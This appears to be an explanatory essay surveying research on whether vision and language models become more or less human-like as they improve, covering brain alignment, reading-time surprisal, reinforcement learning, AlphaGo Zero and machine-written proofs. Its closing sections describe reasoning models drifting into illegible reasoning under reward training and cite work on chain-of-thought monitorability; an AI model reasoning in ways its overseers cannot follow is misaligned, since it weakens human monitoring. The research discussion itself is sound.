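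The clearest evidence that brain alignment is still rising comes from Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*. They trained versions of one vision model, DINOv3, and compared them with human brain scans. Larger versions predicted the scans slightly better, with an average correlation of 0.096 for a version with 21 million parameters and 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion, about 50 times as many. Training made a bigger difference than size. The largest model's score rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 at the end, and it reached half of that final score about 2% of the way through.

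Raugel and colleagues also trained three versions of the same size on 10 million images each, one on everyday photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope pictures of cells. The version trained on everyday photographs matched the brain most closely. This supports Clark's view that machines come to resemble us partly because they learn from what people choose to photograph. For models of any size, areas at the front of the brain were the hardest to match and took much more training than the early visual areas.

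The features that networks share also seem to make them more like us. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied how 162 networks represent 22,248 pictures of objects. They broke down each network's representation into 50 dimensions, such as one with high values for animals or food, and checked how often each dimension reappeared in the other networks. People could say what linked the pictures for 96% of the most widely shared dimensions but only 22% of the least shared. Networks with more of the shared dimensions better predicted monkeys' IT neurons and people's judgements of which objects are similar.

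That only partly fits the hypothesis that capable models converge on one picture of the world, because neither size nor performance explained which networks had the shared dimensions. Design, training data and training goal didn't explain it either. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) does find that better models match the brain more closely, but the link is much weaker for vision than for language. The next section describes a reversal in language too.

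### What a prediction score can miss

Some of the disagreement may come from the score itself. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) found that very different networks had nearly the same alignment with human brain scans. With linear prediction, the usual method, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. Once networks match a second human brain on this score, it can't show whether they are still getting closer. Brain scans are much coarser than recordings from single neurons, though, so this doesn't directly undermine the results from monkeys.

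Two networks can also get the same score in different ways. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) separated the brain's response to pictures into several components. In some cases, a trained network and one with random settings predicted the overall response about equally well but captured different components.

The usual score also measures only how well a network predicts neurons. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) describes earlier work showing that networks predict neurons much better than neurons predict networks. Suppose a network has one unit that responds to animal faces, as a monkey's neuron does, and then acquires another that responds to watermarks. The first unit still predicts the neuron just as well, so the score needn't fall, even though the network has become less like the monkey. The score could therefore understate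 how far networks have moved away from primate vision.

### Training networks to use human features

Fel and colleagues tried to correct the drift by changing what networks train for. An ordinary image network learns by reducing its classification errors. It gets the same credit for a correct answer whether it relied on the dog's face or the photographer's watermark. Their method, the neural harmonizer, adds a second penalty, so that training minimizes

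classification error + λ × (difference between the network's map and the human map).

A larger λ gives more weight to agreement with people. The researchers compare the two maps at several levels of blur, so the network has to get both the general area and the details right. They count only the parts that each map marks as more important than average. When a training picture has no ClickMe map, the network learns from its label alone.

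After harmonization, a vision transformer's alignment with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6% and its ImageNet accuracy improved by 4%, without any change to its design. Two of the other three networks made similar gains, while the last gained a lot of alignment but very little accuracy.

Harmonized networks unsurprisingly produce maps more like people's, since they were trained on human maps. Fel and colleagues found that they also became more like people in the half-second animal test, which was not part of their training. In 2023, Linsley and colleagues compared six harmonized networks with three sets of recordings from monkeys' IT neurons. The networks predicted all three significantly better than the best ordinary network did, although they had never trained on data from a monkey's brain.

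This is good evidence that the drift comes from what networks are trained to do, and that greater accuracy doesn't have to make a network less like us. The same design improved on both measures at once, which couldn't have happened if accuracy caused the drift. It also suggests that the designs of today's networks matter less than their training, at least for matching IT cortex.

Nobody has yet shown that this works at superhuman accuracy. *Adversarial alignment* (2023) lists harmonized networks with accuracies between about 69% and 79%, well below the 85.8% of the best ordinary network in Fel and colleagues' study. Several of those near 76% were more than 70% aligned with people, but three with accuracies between 77% and 79% were only 45% to 52% aligned. The networks also differ in design and in the value of λ, so these results neither prove nor rule out a remaining trade-off between accuracy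 and alignment. Fel and colleagues didn't harmonize the largest models, such as OpenAI's CLIP, because training them costs so much. They also thought models of that size might need more human maps than ClickMe had collected.

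## Do language models grow more like human readers as they improve?

Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text, and people do something similar when they read. After "I poured some milk into my", most readers expect "coffee" or "tea", and they read an expected word faster than an unexpected one. Researchers can compare a model's predictions with people's, word by word, and check whether they become more alike as models improve.

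### Surprisal and reading times

Researchers measure how unexpected a word is to a model by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits, and each halving of the probability adds 1 bit.

According to surprisal theory, the higher a word's surprisal, the more effort it takes to read. The theory concerns the probabilities in the reader's mind, and language models' probabilities are only a substitute for them, as *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) explains. Researchers can estimate the reader's probabilities by asking people to complete unfinished sentences. But people suggest unlikely words so rarely that comparing the probabilities of two such words would take many millions of participants,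 according to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025).

Researchers measure reading times by tracking eye movements or by having readers press a key to reveal each word. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) analysed the eye movements of Spanish readers in Chile. Readers looked at a word about 1.3% longer for each extra bit of surprisal, after adjusting for the word's length and how common it is.

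To compare models, researchers first predict reading times from simple facts, such as each word's length and position in the sentence. They then add a model's surprisal and measure how much the predictions improve. The greater the improvement, the better the model fits human readers.

### The reversal

Several studies from 2018 to 2021 found that better language models predicted people's reading times more accurately. Oh and Schuler (2022), who list these studies in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite. They tested 17 models from three families, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). They compared the models with reading times from 181 people who read ten stories and 10 people who read 67 newspaper editorials. In every family, and for both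 groups of readers, the smallest model fitted best and the fit worsened with each larger model.

A follow-up paper, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023), looked for the point where the trend reverses. It used Pythia, a family of eight models trained on the same text in the same order. Pythia's developers saved copies of each model throughout training, which covered about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of the models predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through training. Model size made no consistent difference at that point, but by the end of training, larger models predicted reading times less well.

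They also trained some much smaller models. Among the smallest of these, larger models fitted readers better, but beyond a certain size the fit got worse. The earlier and later studies could therefore both be right if the earlier ones used models below that size and the later ones used models above it.

The evidence for a decline is stronger for language models than for image networks, because the fit gets worse within a single model as training continues, not just across different networks.

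### Knowing more than the reader

Oh and Linzen think that models fit readers worse because they now predict words better than readers can. Their example is "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". A model that has stored this fact assigns a high probability to "Tupelo", while many readers never knew it or have forgotten it. Suppose the probability is 1/2 for the model and 1/1,024 for a reader. The word's surprisal is then 1 bit for the model and 10 bits for the reader. If each bit adds 1.3% to reading time, the reader will spend about 12% longer on the word than the model's surprisal suggests.

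The models' errors fit this explanation. Oh and Schuler (2022) found that the models underestimated the time people spent on nouns, especially names, and on adjectives, and that larger models underestimated it more. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024) found that the reversal was strongest for the rarest words. Models of every size learned to predict these words late in training, and larger models learned to predict them more accurately.

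Models also see far more text than people do. Oh and Linzen note that an English-speaking child has experienced at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Models also forget less of what they read, and can sometimes memorize a passage after seeing it only a few times.

Language models also have better short-term memory than people. Someone reading a long novel may lose track of a minor character, but a model can still use every earlier mention that fits in its context window. When a passage appears twice in a text, models predict the words of the second copy with probability close to 1. People read the second copy faster than the first, but not as fast as they would if they remembered it word for word.

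Readers stumble over sentences like "The old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be a verb. The surprisal of large models predicts only mild difficulty with these sentences, perhaps because the models can keep several possible structures in memory at once.

If models retain too much of a text, giving them less context should make them fit people better. Oh and Linzen cite several studies in which this happened, for instance when researchers gave the model only a few recent words. But shortening the context doesn't always improve the fit. In the Chilean data, cutting it from 20 words to three reduced the effect of surprisal by about a third.

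Oh and Linzen propose building models with more human-like memory and training them on less text. Teams in the annual BabyLM Challenge train models on no more than 100 million words. These models learn a good deal about how language works, but when Oh and Linzen wrote, nobody knew whether the models' predictions would match readers' more closely.

### Predictions from the last word or two

A much simpler model may be closer to what guides our eyes. An n-gram model predicts each word from the few words before it, by counting how often they have occurred together. Suppose "the" appears 1,000 times in a collection of texts and is followed by "beans" twice. The probability of "beans" after "the" is then 1/500, which is a surprisal of about 9 bits. This is a two-word, or bigram, prediction. A three-word, or trigram, prediction could also use "spill" before "the", which would make "beans" much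 more likely.

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, argue that these simple statistics affect reading times more than the complex patterns that large models learn. Their argument is based on timing. Readers spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word on average, and the brain needs at least 110 milliseconds to prepare an eye movement. But the N400, an electrical brain response thought to show a word's meaning becoming active, comes 300 to 500 milliseconds after someone sees the word. The brain must often decide to move the eyes before it has fully worked out what the preceding words mean, so it may rely on little more than which words they were.

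To test this, they counted word sequences in six collections of text, some with trillions of tokens, and compared the counts with people's reading times. Single-word and bigram frequencies matched the reading times better than the frequencies of longer sequences did. They then followed Pythia and two other families of models through training. The more a model's surprisal resembled that of bigrams or trigrams, the better it matched reading times. Pythia's predictions are most like those of bigrams and trigrams after about two billion tokens of training, which is also when Oh and Schuler found the best fit to readers.

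The match in timing is striking, but anything else that peaks early in training would show the same correlation. The n-gram and rare-word explanations could also both be true, because a model that hasn't yet learned where Elvis was born has to rely on more general patterns, such as which words tend to follow "city of".

Michaelov and Levy cite research in which more powerful models predicted the N400 better than weaker ones did, so the decline in fit may be limited to certain measures of reading. They also don't claim that people use only short sequences.

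### A different result in Chinese

The decline also depends on what people are reading. For *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five Chinese models on the same 30 billion tokens and compared them with eye-tracking data from people reading a detective novel, news reports and encyclopedia-style passages. The table shows how much each model's surprisal improved predictions of total reading time, averaged over the later part of training. The scores depend on the amount of data, so they can be compared only within a row.

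| Text | 14 million parameters | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Larger models fitted readers of the novel better, though the gains became small. For the news reports, the fit was best at 160 million parameters. For the encyclopedia-style passages, the largest model fitted readers far worse than the smallest.

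The n-gram explanation accounts for only part of this. During training, the largest model's predictions became less like those of a trigram model, by the same amount for the novel as for the news. But the model's fit to total reading time fell 24% from its peak for the news and only 3% for the novel.

The type of text might matter because a model's knowledge of facts gives it a bigger advantage over readers in an encyclopedia article than in a detective story. But Zhu and colleagues had only one novel, so they couldn't separate the effect of its genre from that of its other unusual features. Fiction alone can't explain the exception, because in English larger models had also fitted readers of stories worse, and Michaelov and Levy's pattern held for people reading a novel. The largest Chinese model was also small by current standards, so the fit for the novel might still get worse with larger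 models.

### Brain scans and internal states

Surprisal can predict both reading times and brain activity. In *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, Lin and Schuler (2025) tested the same 17 models that Oh and Schuler had used in 2022 on two sets of brain scans, one from 78 people listening to stories and the other from a smaller group reading short passages. In both sets, surprisal from larger models predicted brain activity worse. The trend was less regular than for reading times, and it was no longer statistically significant in the second set when they averaged the scans across people.

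Most studies comparing language models with brain scans use the models' internal activity instead of their surprisal, and these tend to give the opposite result. As with image networks, researchers fit a weighted sum of a model's internal values to the recordings. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 such comparisons published since 2023. In one, by Antonello and colleagues, predictions of the recordings improved with the logarithm of model size, so growing from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters helped about as much as growing from 10 billion to 100 billion. Two other groups also found that larger models did better.

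The review treats this as evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, assuming that brains share the representation that models are converging on. But it also describes work by Hosseini and colleagues, in which models trained on 100 million words predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions, even though the extra text made the models better at predicting words.

Beyond a certain size, larger models may also stop getting better at predicting brain activity. Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, tested three families of models on brain scans of nine people listening to stories. Models with about 3 billion parameters predicted the scans as well as models with 7 to 14 billion, while those with 1 to 1.5 billion did clearly worse. In the Qwen family, the 3-billion and 14-billion models had the same average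 score to three decimal places.

That is good evidence of a plateau, at least in this test. But the researchers gave every model at most 20 words of context, so the test couldn't have detected whether larger models make better use of what happened earlier in a story.

### More numbers to fit with

Larger models also have an advantage in these tests that may have nothing to do with language. Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, first tested 25 trained models. The smallest have 768 internal values for each word, and the largest have 9,216. A weighted sum of twelve times as many values has many more chances to include some that track a person's reading or brain activity.

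They estimated this advantage with untrained models, whose parameters are still random. An untrained model can't predict words, but its internal values still contain some simple information, such as how far into the sentence a word comes. On four of the five datasets, which included reading times and brain scans, larger untrained models consistently predicted the human data better than smaller ones.

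The researchers subtracted each untrained model's score from its trained version's score to measure what training contributed. Suppose a small model scores 0.10 before training and 0.20 after, while a large one scores 0.22 and 0.26. The large model has the higher final score, but training added only 0.04 to it, compared with 0.10 for the small one. The real results followed this pattern, with training adding less as models grew. On three of the datasets, its contribution fell to zero at around a few billion parameters.

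Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models may process language less like people do. Their results give good reason to doubt that rising scores for predicting brain activity show growing similarity, but the evidence that similarity declines is weaker. Trained and untrained models may predict some of the same brain activity for different reasons, and subtracting the untrained model's score from the trained model's can't show this. Lin and colleagues also describe a study by AlKhamissi and colleagues that compared the same number of internal units from every model and found that larger models predicted brain activity neither better nor worse than smaller ones.

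Results plateaued at 3 billion parameters, even though larger models usually have more internal values for each word, which should have given them an advantage.

### Why the two measures disagree

Whether larger models predict human reading better or worse depends mostly on whether researchers use the models' surprisal or their internal states, not on whether they are predicting reading times or brain scans. In English, surprisal from larger models predicted both reading times and brain scans worse. When Lin and colleagues used internal states without subtracting anything, larger models did better on two of the three sets of reading times and one of the two sets of scans.

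Surprisal is a single number for each word, computed from the model's final prediction. If the model learns where Elvis was born, its surprisal at "Tupelo" might fall from 10 bits to 1, while many readers are as surprised as before. Researchers can rescale all the values together, but this can't restore the lost difference in surprisal between "Tupelo" and a word everyone expects.

An internal state contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, and researchers fit a weighted sum of them to the human data. After the model has learned the fact, some of those numbers may still indicate that "Tupelo" is an uncommon place name. The fitted weights can be large for those numbers and near zero for the rest. The score therefore needn't fall when a model acquires features that people lack, as with the image network that learns to detect watermarks.

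Kuribayashi and colleagues found more direct evidence of this in a 2025 study, which Lin and colleagues also describe. Surprisal calculated from the middle layers of language models fitted human data better than surprisal from the final layer. Large models may therefore form fairly human-like expectations partway through their processing, then refine them into predictions that are too good to match ours.

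### Training a model away from the brain

These comparisons can't show whether a model needs the features it shares with the brain. Merlin and Toneva (2026) tested this in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* by trying to remove those features. They used three fairly small models (BERT, GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama) and brain scans of people reading either a Harry Potter chapter or stories from a radio programme.

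They trained each model to keep predicting words in the text while making its internal state less useful for predicting the scans. To do this, they added a component that learned to predict the scans from that internal state. Normally, the corrections from such a component would also change the rest of the model to make the scans easier to predict. The researchers reversed those corrections, so the rest of the model changed to make the scans harder to predict.

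This kind of training could damage a model for reasons unrelated to the brain, so the researchers also trained comparison models in the same way on shuffled scans that no longer matched the text. They compared a pair of models only if both predicted words about equally well and the one trained on unshuffled scans predicted brain activity significantly worse. For BERT, the models for six of the eight Harry Potter readers met this standard.

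The researchers then used more than 200 datasets to test how much linguistic information could be read from the models' internal states, for example by having a simple classifier identify a word's part of speech. The models trained to match brain activity less closely did worse overall, especially on grammar and meaning. The difference was clear for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it fell just short of statistical significance for the Harry Potter scans (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent for the radio stories, where the training had removed less of the alignment. Models trained to predict the scans better also did better on the language tests.

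Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence, but their results support a narrower claim, that some of the information that predicts brain activity is also information about grammar and meaning. That makes sense, since people have to process both to understand a story. But the models that had lost some of this information still predicted the text about as well as the comparison models, so the lost information wasn't necessary for the task they were originally trained to do.

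Language models seem to rely on some of the features they share with the brain, but their linguistic skill can change without affecting how well they predict brain activity. When Oota and colleagues compressed their models, for example by storing the parameters less precisely, the models often got worse at grammar, word forms and the links between sentences. With most compression methods, though, they predicted brain scans about as well as before.

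## What happens when machines stop learning from people?

Almost every network in the last two sections learned from photographs or text that people had made. If Clark is right, a machine that learned without such data should resemble us much less. It should still keep some resemblance if Huh and colleagues are right, as long as it faces the same world and similar tasks.

### The pull of human text

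A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of mostly human writing. Its loss is its average surprisal at the words that actually follow. It can minimize this only by giving each word the probability that the word has in human writing. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, take from earlier research a formula for the lowest loss a model can reach with *C* computing operations:

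*L*(*C*) = 1070*C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

Even a perfect predictor would have a loss of 1.7, because people could continue most sentences in several ways. A model's loss exceeds that minimum by about 0.20 with 10²⁴ operations and by 0.10 with a hundred times as many. Halving the gap again takes nearly another hundredfold increase.

Gundlach and colleagues use the formula to argue that cheap models will catch up with expensive ones, because both benefit from better chips and methods and approach the same limit. A developer whose spending grows 3.6-fold every year therefore eventually has little advantage over one who never spends more than $1,000. They argue that models converge on one another, not on people, but the limit the models approach is the pattern of human writing.

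The argument also implies a ceiling on ability. On this view, predicting human text takes a limited number of abilities, and models master rarer and narrower ones as they grow. The ceiling is well above any one person's ability. A model that could predict the results of every published experiment from its method would know more than the scientists did when they started. Approaching the ceiling doesn't make a model read as people do, since in English the best predictors of text tend to match human readers less closely. But pretraining on existing text doesn't reward a model for finding a proof that nobody has written down.

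Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their argument holds once models are trained with reinforcement learning or on text they generate themselves. Both kinds of training change what a model learns, not just how well it learns.

### Rewards for results

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for results. In the version now common for mathematics and programming, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program checks only the answer. Suppose the problem is to find the total price of three notebooks at $4 each and two pens at $2 each. One model multiplies, adds and answers $16. Another writes fragments that nobody can follow and also answers $16. Both get full marks. If they were being trained to copy a worked solution instead, the second model would lose marks for nearly every word.

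In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) measure a model's drift by how much worse it predicts human reasoning and answers than the true human probabilities would, which is the same kind of gap that pretraining narrows. They prove that training the model to copy a fixed set of examples keeps the drift below some finite limit, while rewarding answers alone sets no limit.

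Any cap on drift also provably lowers the highest reward a model can reach, because the highest reward requires complete certainty about the best answer. Suppose people get a certain sum wrong 2% of the time. As a model's error rate on that sum approaches zero, so does the probability it gives to people's wrong answers, and its measured drift grows without limit. This would happen even if the model explained every step in plain English, so the proof doesn't show that a very capable machine has to stop writing like a person.

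Sullivan and Koller argue that a model's reasoning must also drift when a problem is too hard for people. If the model wrote what people usually write and then gave the right answer, it would have to be using the words differently. But it could instead write a correct argument that people can follow, even if they rarely think of it.

Even without a limit, models may not drift far. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a pretrained model, and research that Sullivan and Koller cite found that it tends to settle on solutions close to that model. Other work they cite found that it mostly draws out abilities the model already had, although long training on unfamiliar problems can produce new ones.

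### The same network with and without human games

Go allows a cleaner test because a program can learn it without human examples. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started with the rules and random moves and learned by repeating four steps.

1. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning.
2. A search uses those suggestions to explore 1,600 continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
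3. The program plays the game to the end against itself, choosing each move this way.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its suggestions move towards the search's choices and its estimates towards the actual result.

The researchers also trained an identical network on amateurs' games to predict the human move. They then tested both networks, and a larger self-taught one, on games between professionals.

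| Training | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The self-taught program beat the human-trained one within its first day of training, but its network predicted professional players' moves less accurately. Silver and colleagues suggest that it may have been learning a different kind of strategy from the one people use. This supports the view that machines grow apart from people once they stop imitating them.

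The self-taught network had never seen a human move, yet it chose the professional's move almost half the time, about 90% as often as the network trained to imitate people. A random guess on an empty Go board would be right one time in 361. The larger network came even closer to the professionals' choices, but its training time also differed, so we can't tell whether size or training time helped.

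The self-taught networks were also better at predicting who would win the professionals' games, according to the paper's table, although its main text reports the opposite. The comparison of these predictions is less even, because the human-trained network's training put very little weight on predicting winners.

Some of the agreement may come from positions with only one good move, as in chess, but these percentages don't show how much.

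After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was greedily capturing stones, much as human beginners do. By 19 hours it was playing for territory and influence, and had learned the basics of which groups of stones can survive. It rediscovered at least five of the standard corner sequences that professionals use. At one point the sequence it played most often was also common in professional play, but it later switched to a previously unknown variation. Ladders, which are long chases across the board, are among the first things that people learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later.

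Clark's argument can't explain these similarities, since the program learned from no human data. They must come mostly from the game, because everyone who plays it faces the same problems. Professionals have since learned from such programs too, so the same test on recent games would probably find more agreement. But people and machines have the same rules and goal in Go, which is true of few other activities.

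### The forecast that experience will replace human data

David Silver, who helped lead the AlphaGo Zero project, and Richard Sutton predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that data from machines' own actions will eventually dwarf the human data in today's systems. They think models have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong system. They also point out that new theorems and technologies aren't in human data.

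Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof-checking system. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They say it learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. Because it started from human proofs, it is a weaker example of learning without people than AlphaGo Zero.

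Silver and Sutton think human judgement also limits what machines can achieve. If an expert rates a machine's proposed experiments before anyone runs them, the machine will learn to propose what the expert expects to work, and a strange but better experiment will get a low mark. They would instead base the reward on measured results, such as the strength of a new material.

They also expect machines to stop reasoning as we do. They think human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for thought, and they think machines could discover more efficient ones for themselves. A machine that copied human reasoning would also copy its errors. They write that a machine trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics.

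That history also gives some support to the view that machines and people will converge. People gave up those explanations by testing them against the world, without machines' help. A machine that ran its own tests would probably escape our current mistakes sooner, but it might arrive at theories that people would have reached later.

The forecast also depends on finding good rewards. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the earlier self-taught programs worked in simulations with one precisely defined goal, and never progressed to the open-ended problems of real life. They think machines that act in the world will find plenty of signals to learn from, including costs, exam results and energy use. But a single number can be a poor measure of what people want.

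### Language models after pretraining

The comparison is less clean for language models because developers mix several kinds of training. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which can include example answers, human ratings and rewards for correct results.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how post-training affects a model's fit with human behaviour. They collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with almost 26 million responses from 208,021 people. They measured a model's surprisal at each response, meaning how improbable the model rated it, so a lower score meant a better fit.

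Post-trained models were worse than their base models at predicting people in almost every comparison. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. Part of the reason might be that post-trained models give less varied answers. But Binz and colleagues found that the models' most likely answers also matched people's less often than before, which reduced variety alone wouldn't explain.

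Newer base models fitted people better than older ones. But in the Qwen family, instruction training reduced this fit by 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation and by 0.16 in version 3.5. The finished assistants aren't necessarily becoming less human-like, because the base models they start from are becoming more so.

The loss was greatest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's biases and mental shortcuts, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. If a psychologist asks people to work out 17 × 24 in their heads, many will get it wrong. To predict their answers well, a model has to reproduce mistakes that a good assistant must avoid.

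These results cover all post-training, so they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning or show what happens when human data disappears. Human ratings can make a model less like a person, because people favor answers they would like to receive, which may differ from what they would say themselves. Further training can also make a model more like a person. Centaur, a model trained on human choices in psychology experiments, predicted people's behavior better than its base model did, even on new tasks. As with the image networks that learned from human maps, the result depends on what the training rewards.

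Sullivan and Koller isolated the effect of reward on written reasoning. They trained each of three small base models on school-level maths problems, either by having it copy worked solutions or by rewarding correct answers. To see how readable the reasoning was, they cut it off at various points and had other language models guess the final answer from the fragment, without seeing the question.

Llama's and Gemma's reasoning became harder to follow after training by reward, even when the researchers compared versions that were about equally accurate. The training made almost no difference to how easy Qwen's reasoning was to follow. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and it improved mostly by learning to stop once it had given an answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that a model's reasoning drifts when it has to learn something new. That is plausible, but it is based on a contrast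 between one model and two others.

The readers in this test were small language models, not people, and reasoning can be hard to follow just because it is muddled. After training by reward, Llama solved 23% of the problems and Gemma only 12%. In one answer, Llama confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it, which could be an ordinary mistake rather than a new way of using words.

The researchers also tested whether separate copies of a model could follow one another's reasoning. Llama and Gemma copies trained by reward were worse at this than copies that learned from worked solutions, so their reasoning wasn't moving towards a common machine language. This is compatible with the evidence that models' internal representations converge, but it shows that models can start out the same, practise the same task and still end up writing differently.

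Larger models show clearer signs of drift. Sullivan and Koller describe how DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. Bilingual people switch languages too, so the switching alone needn't make a model less human. In one evaluation, GPT-5's reasoning included the line "Ear illusions." Jose found in 2025 that leading models did considerably worse when researchers removed the illegible parts of the models' reasoning, so those parts were apparently useful.

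### Whether machine proofs look human

If machines develop their own ways of thinking, mathematics is a likely place to see it, because a computer can check a formal proof without a person having to understand it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that within about a week, human researchers had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture. At least in this case, people could understand the machine's idea well enough to reuse it. The idea may still have been unfamiliar at first, as a Go program's new moves were until professionals studied them.

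The reaction was more divided in October, when OpenAI released 722 papers, most of them by an unreleased model, on 372 open problems. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told Roberts in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that one of the proofs would have earned a person an instant Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. But Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He said that as a journal editor he would have put it straight in the bin.

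Peter Woit of Columbia University complained in his blog post *Slopocalypse* that the release was sloppy at every level and that some of the proofs were wrong. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports a worry that mathematicians may be unable to build on results without clear working.

These are mostly complaints about the writing and the lack of checking. How readable a paper is doesn't show whether its methods are familiar. Mathematicians would have to work through the proofs to find out how many rely on familiar techniques, and according to Tom's Hardware, checking them all could take years. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge also alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas in an earlier result on fluid flow, which the company denies. If they are right, at least some of the thinking behind that result was human.

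Machines can write convincingly like humans too. Mathematicians who tested OpenAI's o4-mini in 2025 were amazed by how much it sounded like one of them, according to Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that this is a problem, because readers could once recognize bad mathematicians by their bad writing. Readers can therefore learn little from a proof's human style about how a machine found it, or even whether it is right.

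### Why companies still need machines to suit people

Companies have a strong reason to keep their products understandable, because people have to use them. Sullivan and Koller mention that users of Anthropic's Claude models have complained about sentences such as "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge. Some people have built tools to translate this style into plain English. DeepSeek's researchers made their model's reasoning more readable by penalizing it for mixing languages, but the model then performed worse.

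But this pressure acts mainly on what users see. A model can explain its answer in plain English after reaching it through reasoning that nobody could follow. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that before reasoning models, almost all the pressure on a model during training came from text that people had written or rated. Rewards for correct answers don't depend on such text. People might still influence the reasoning indirectly if they see it while rating answers and prefer models whose reasoning makes sense to them.

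Binz and colleagues think that training for user engagement is one of the things that makes models behave less like people. Users may like an assistant partly because, unlike a person, it never gets tired or bored.

Silver and Sutton also expect people to keep a role in training. In their proposal, a user sets a goal such as getting fitter, and the machine learns from measurements such as heart rate and hours of sleep. The user's satisfaction then helps determine which measurements count. They distinguish between an expert who judges a cake recipe in advance and someone who eats the cake and says whether it was good. A machine that learned from the eaters would have to find out what people enjoy, but it could arrive at the recipe by a method no cook would recognize.
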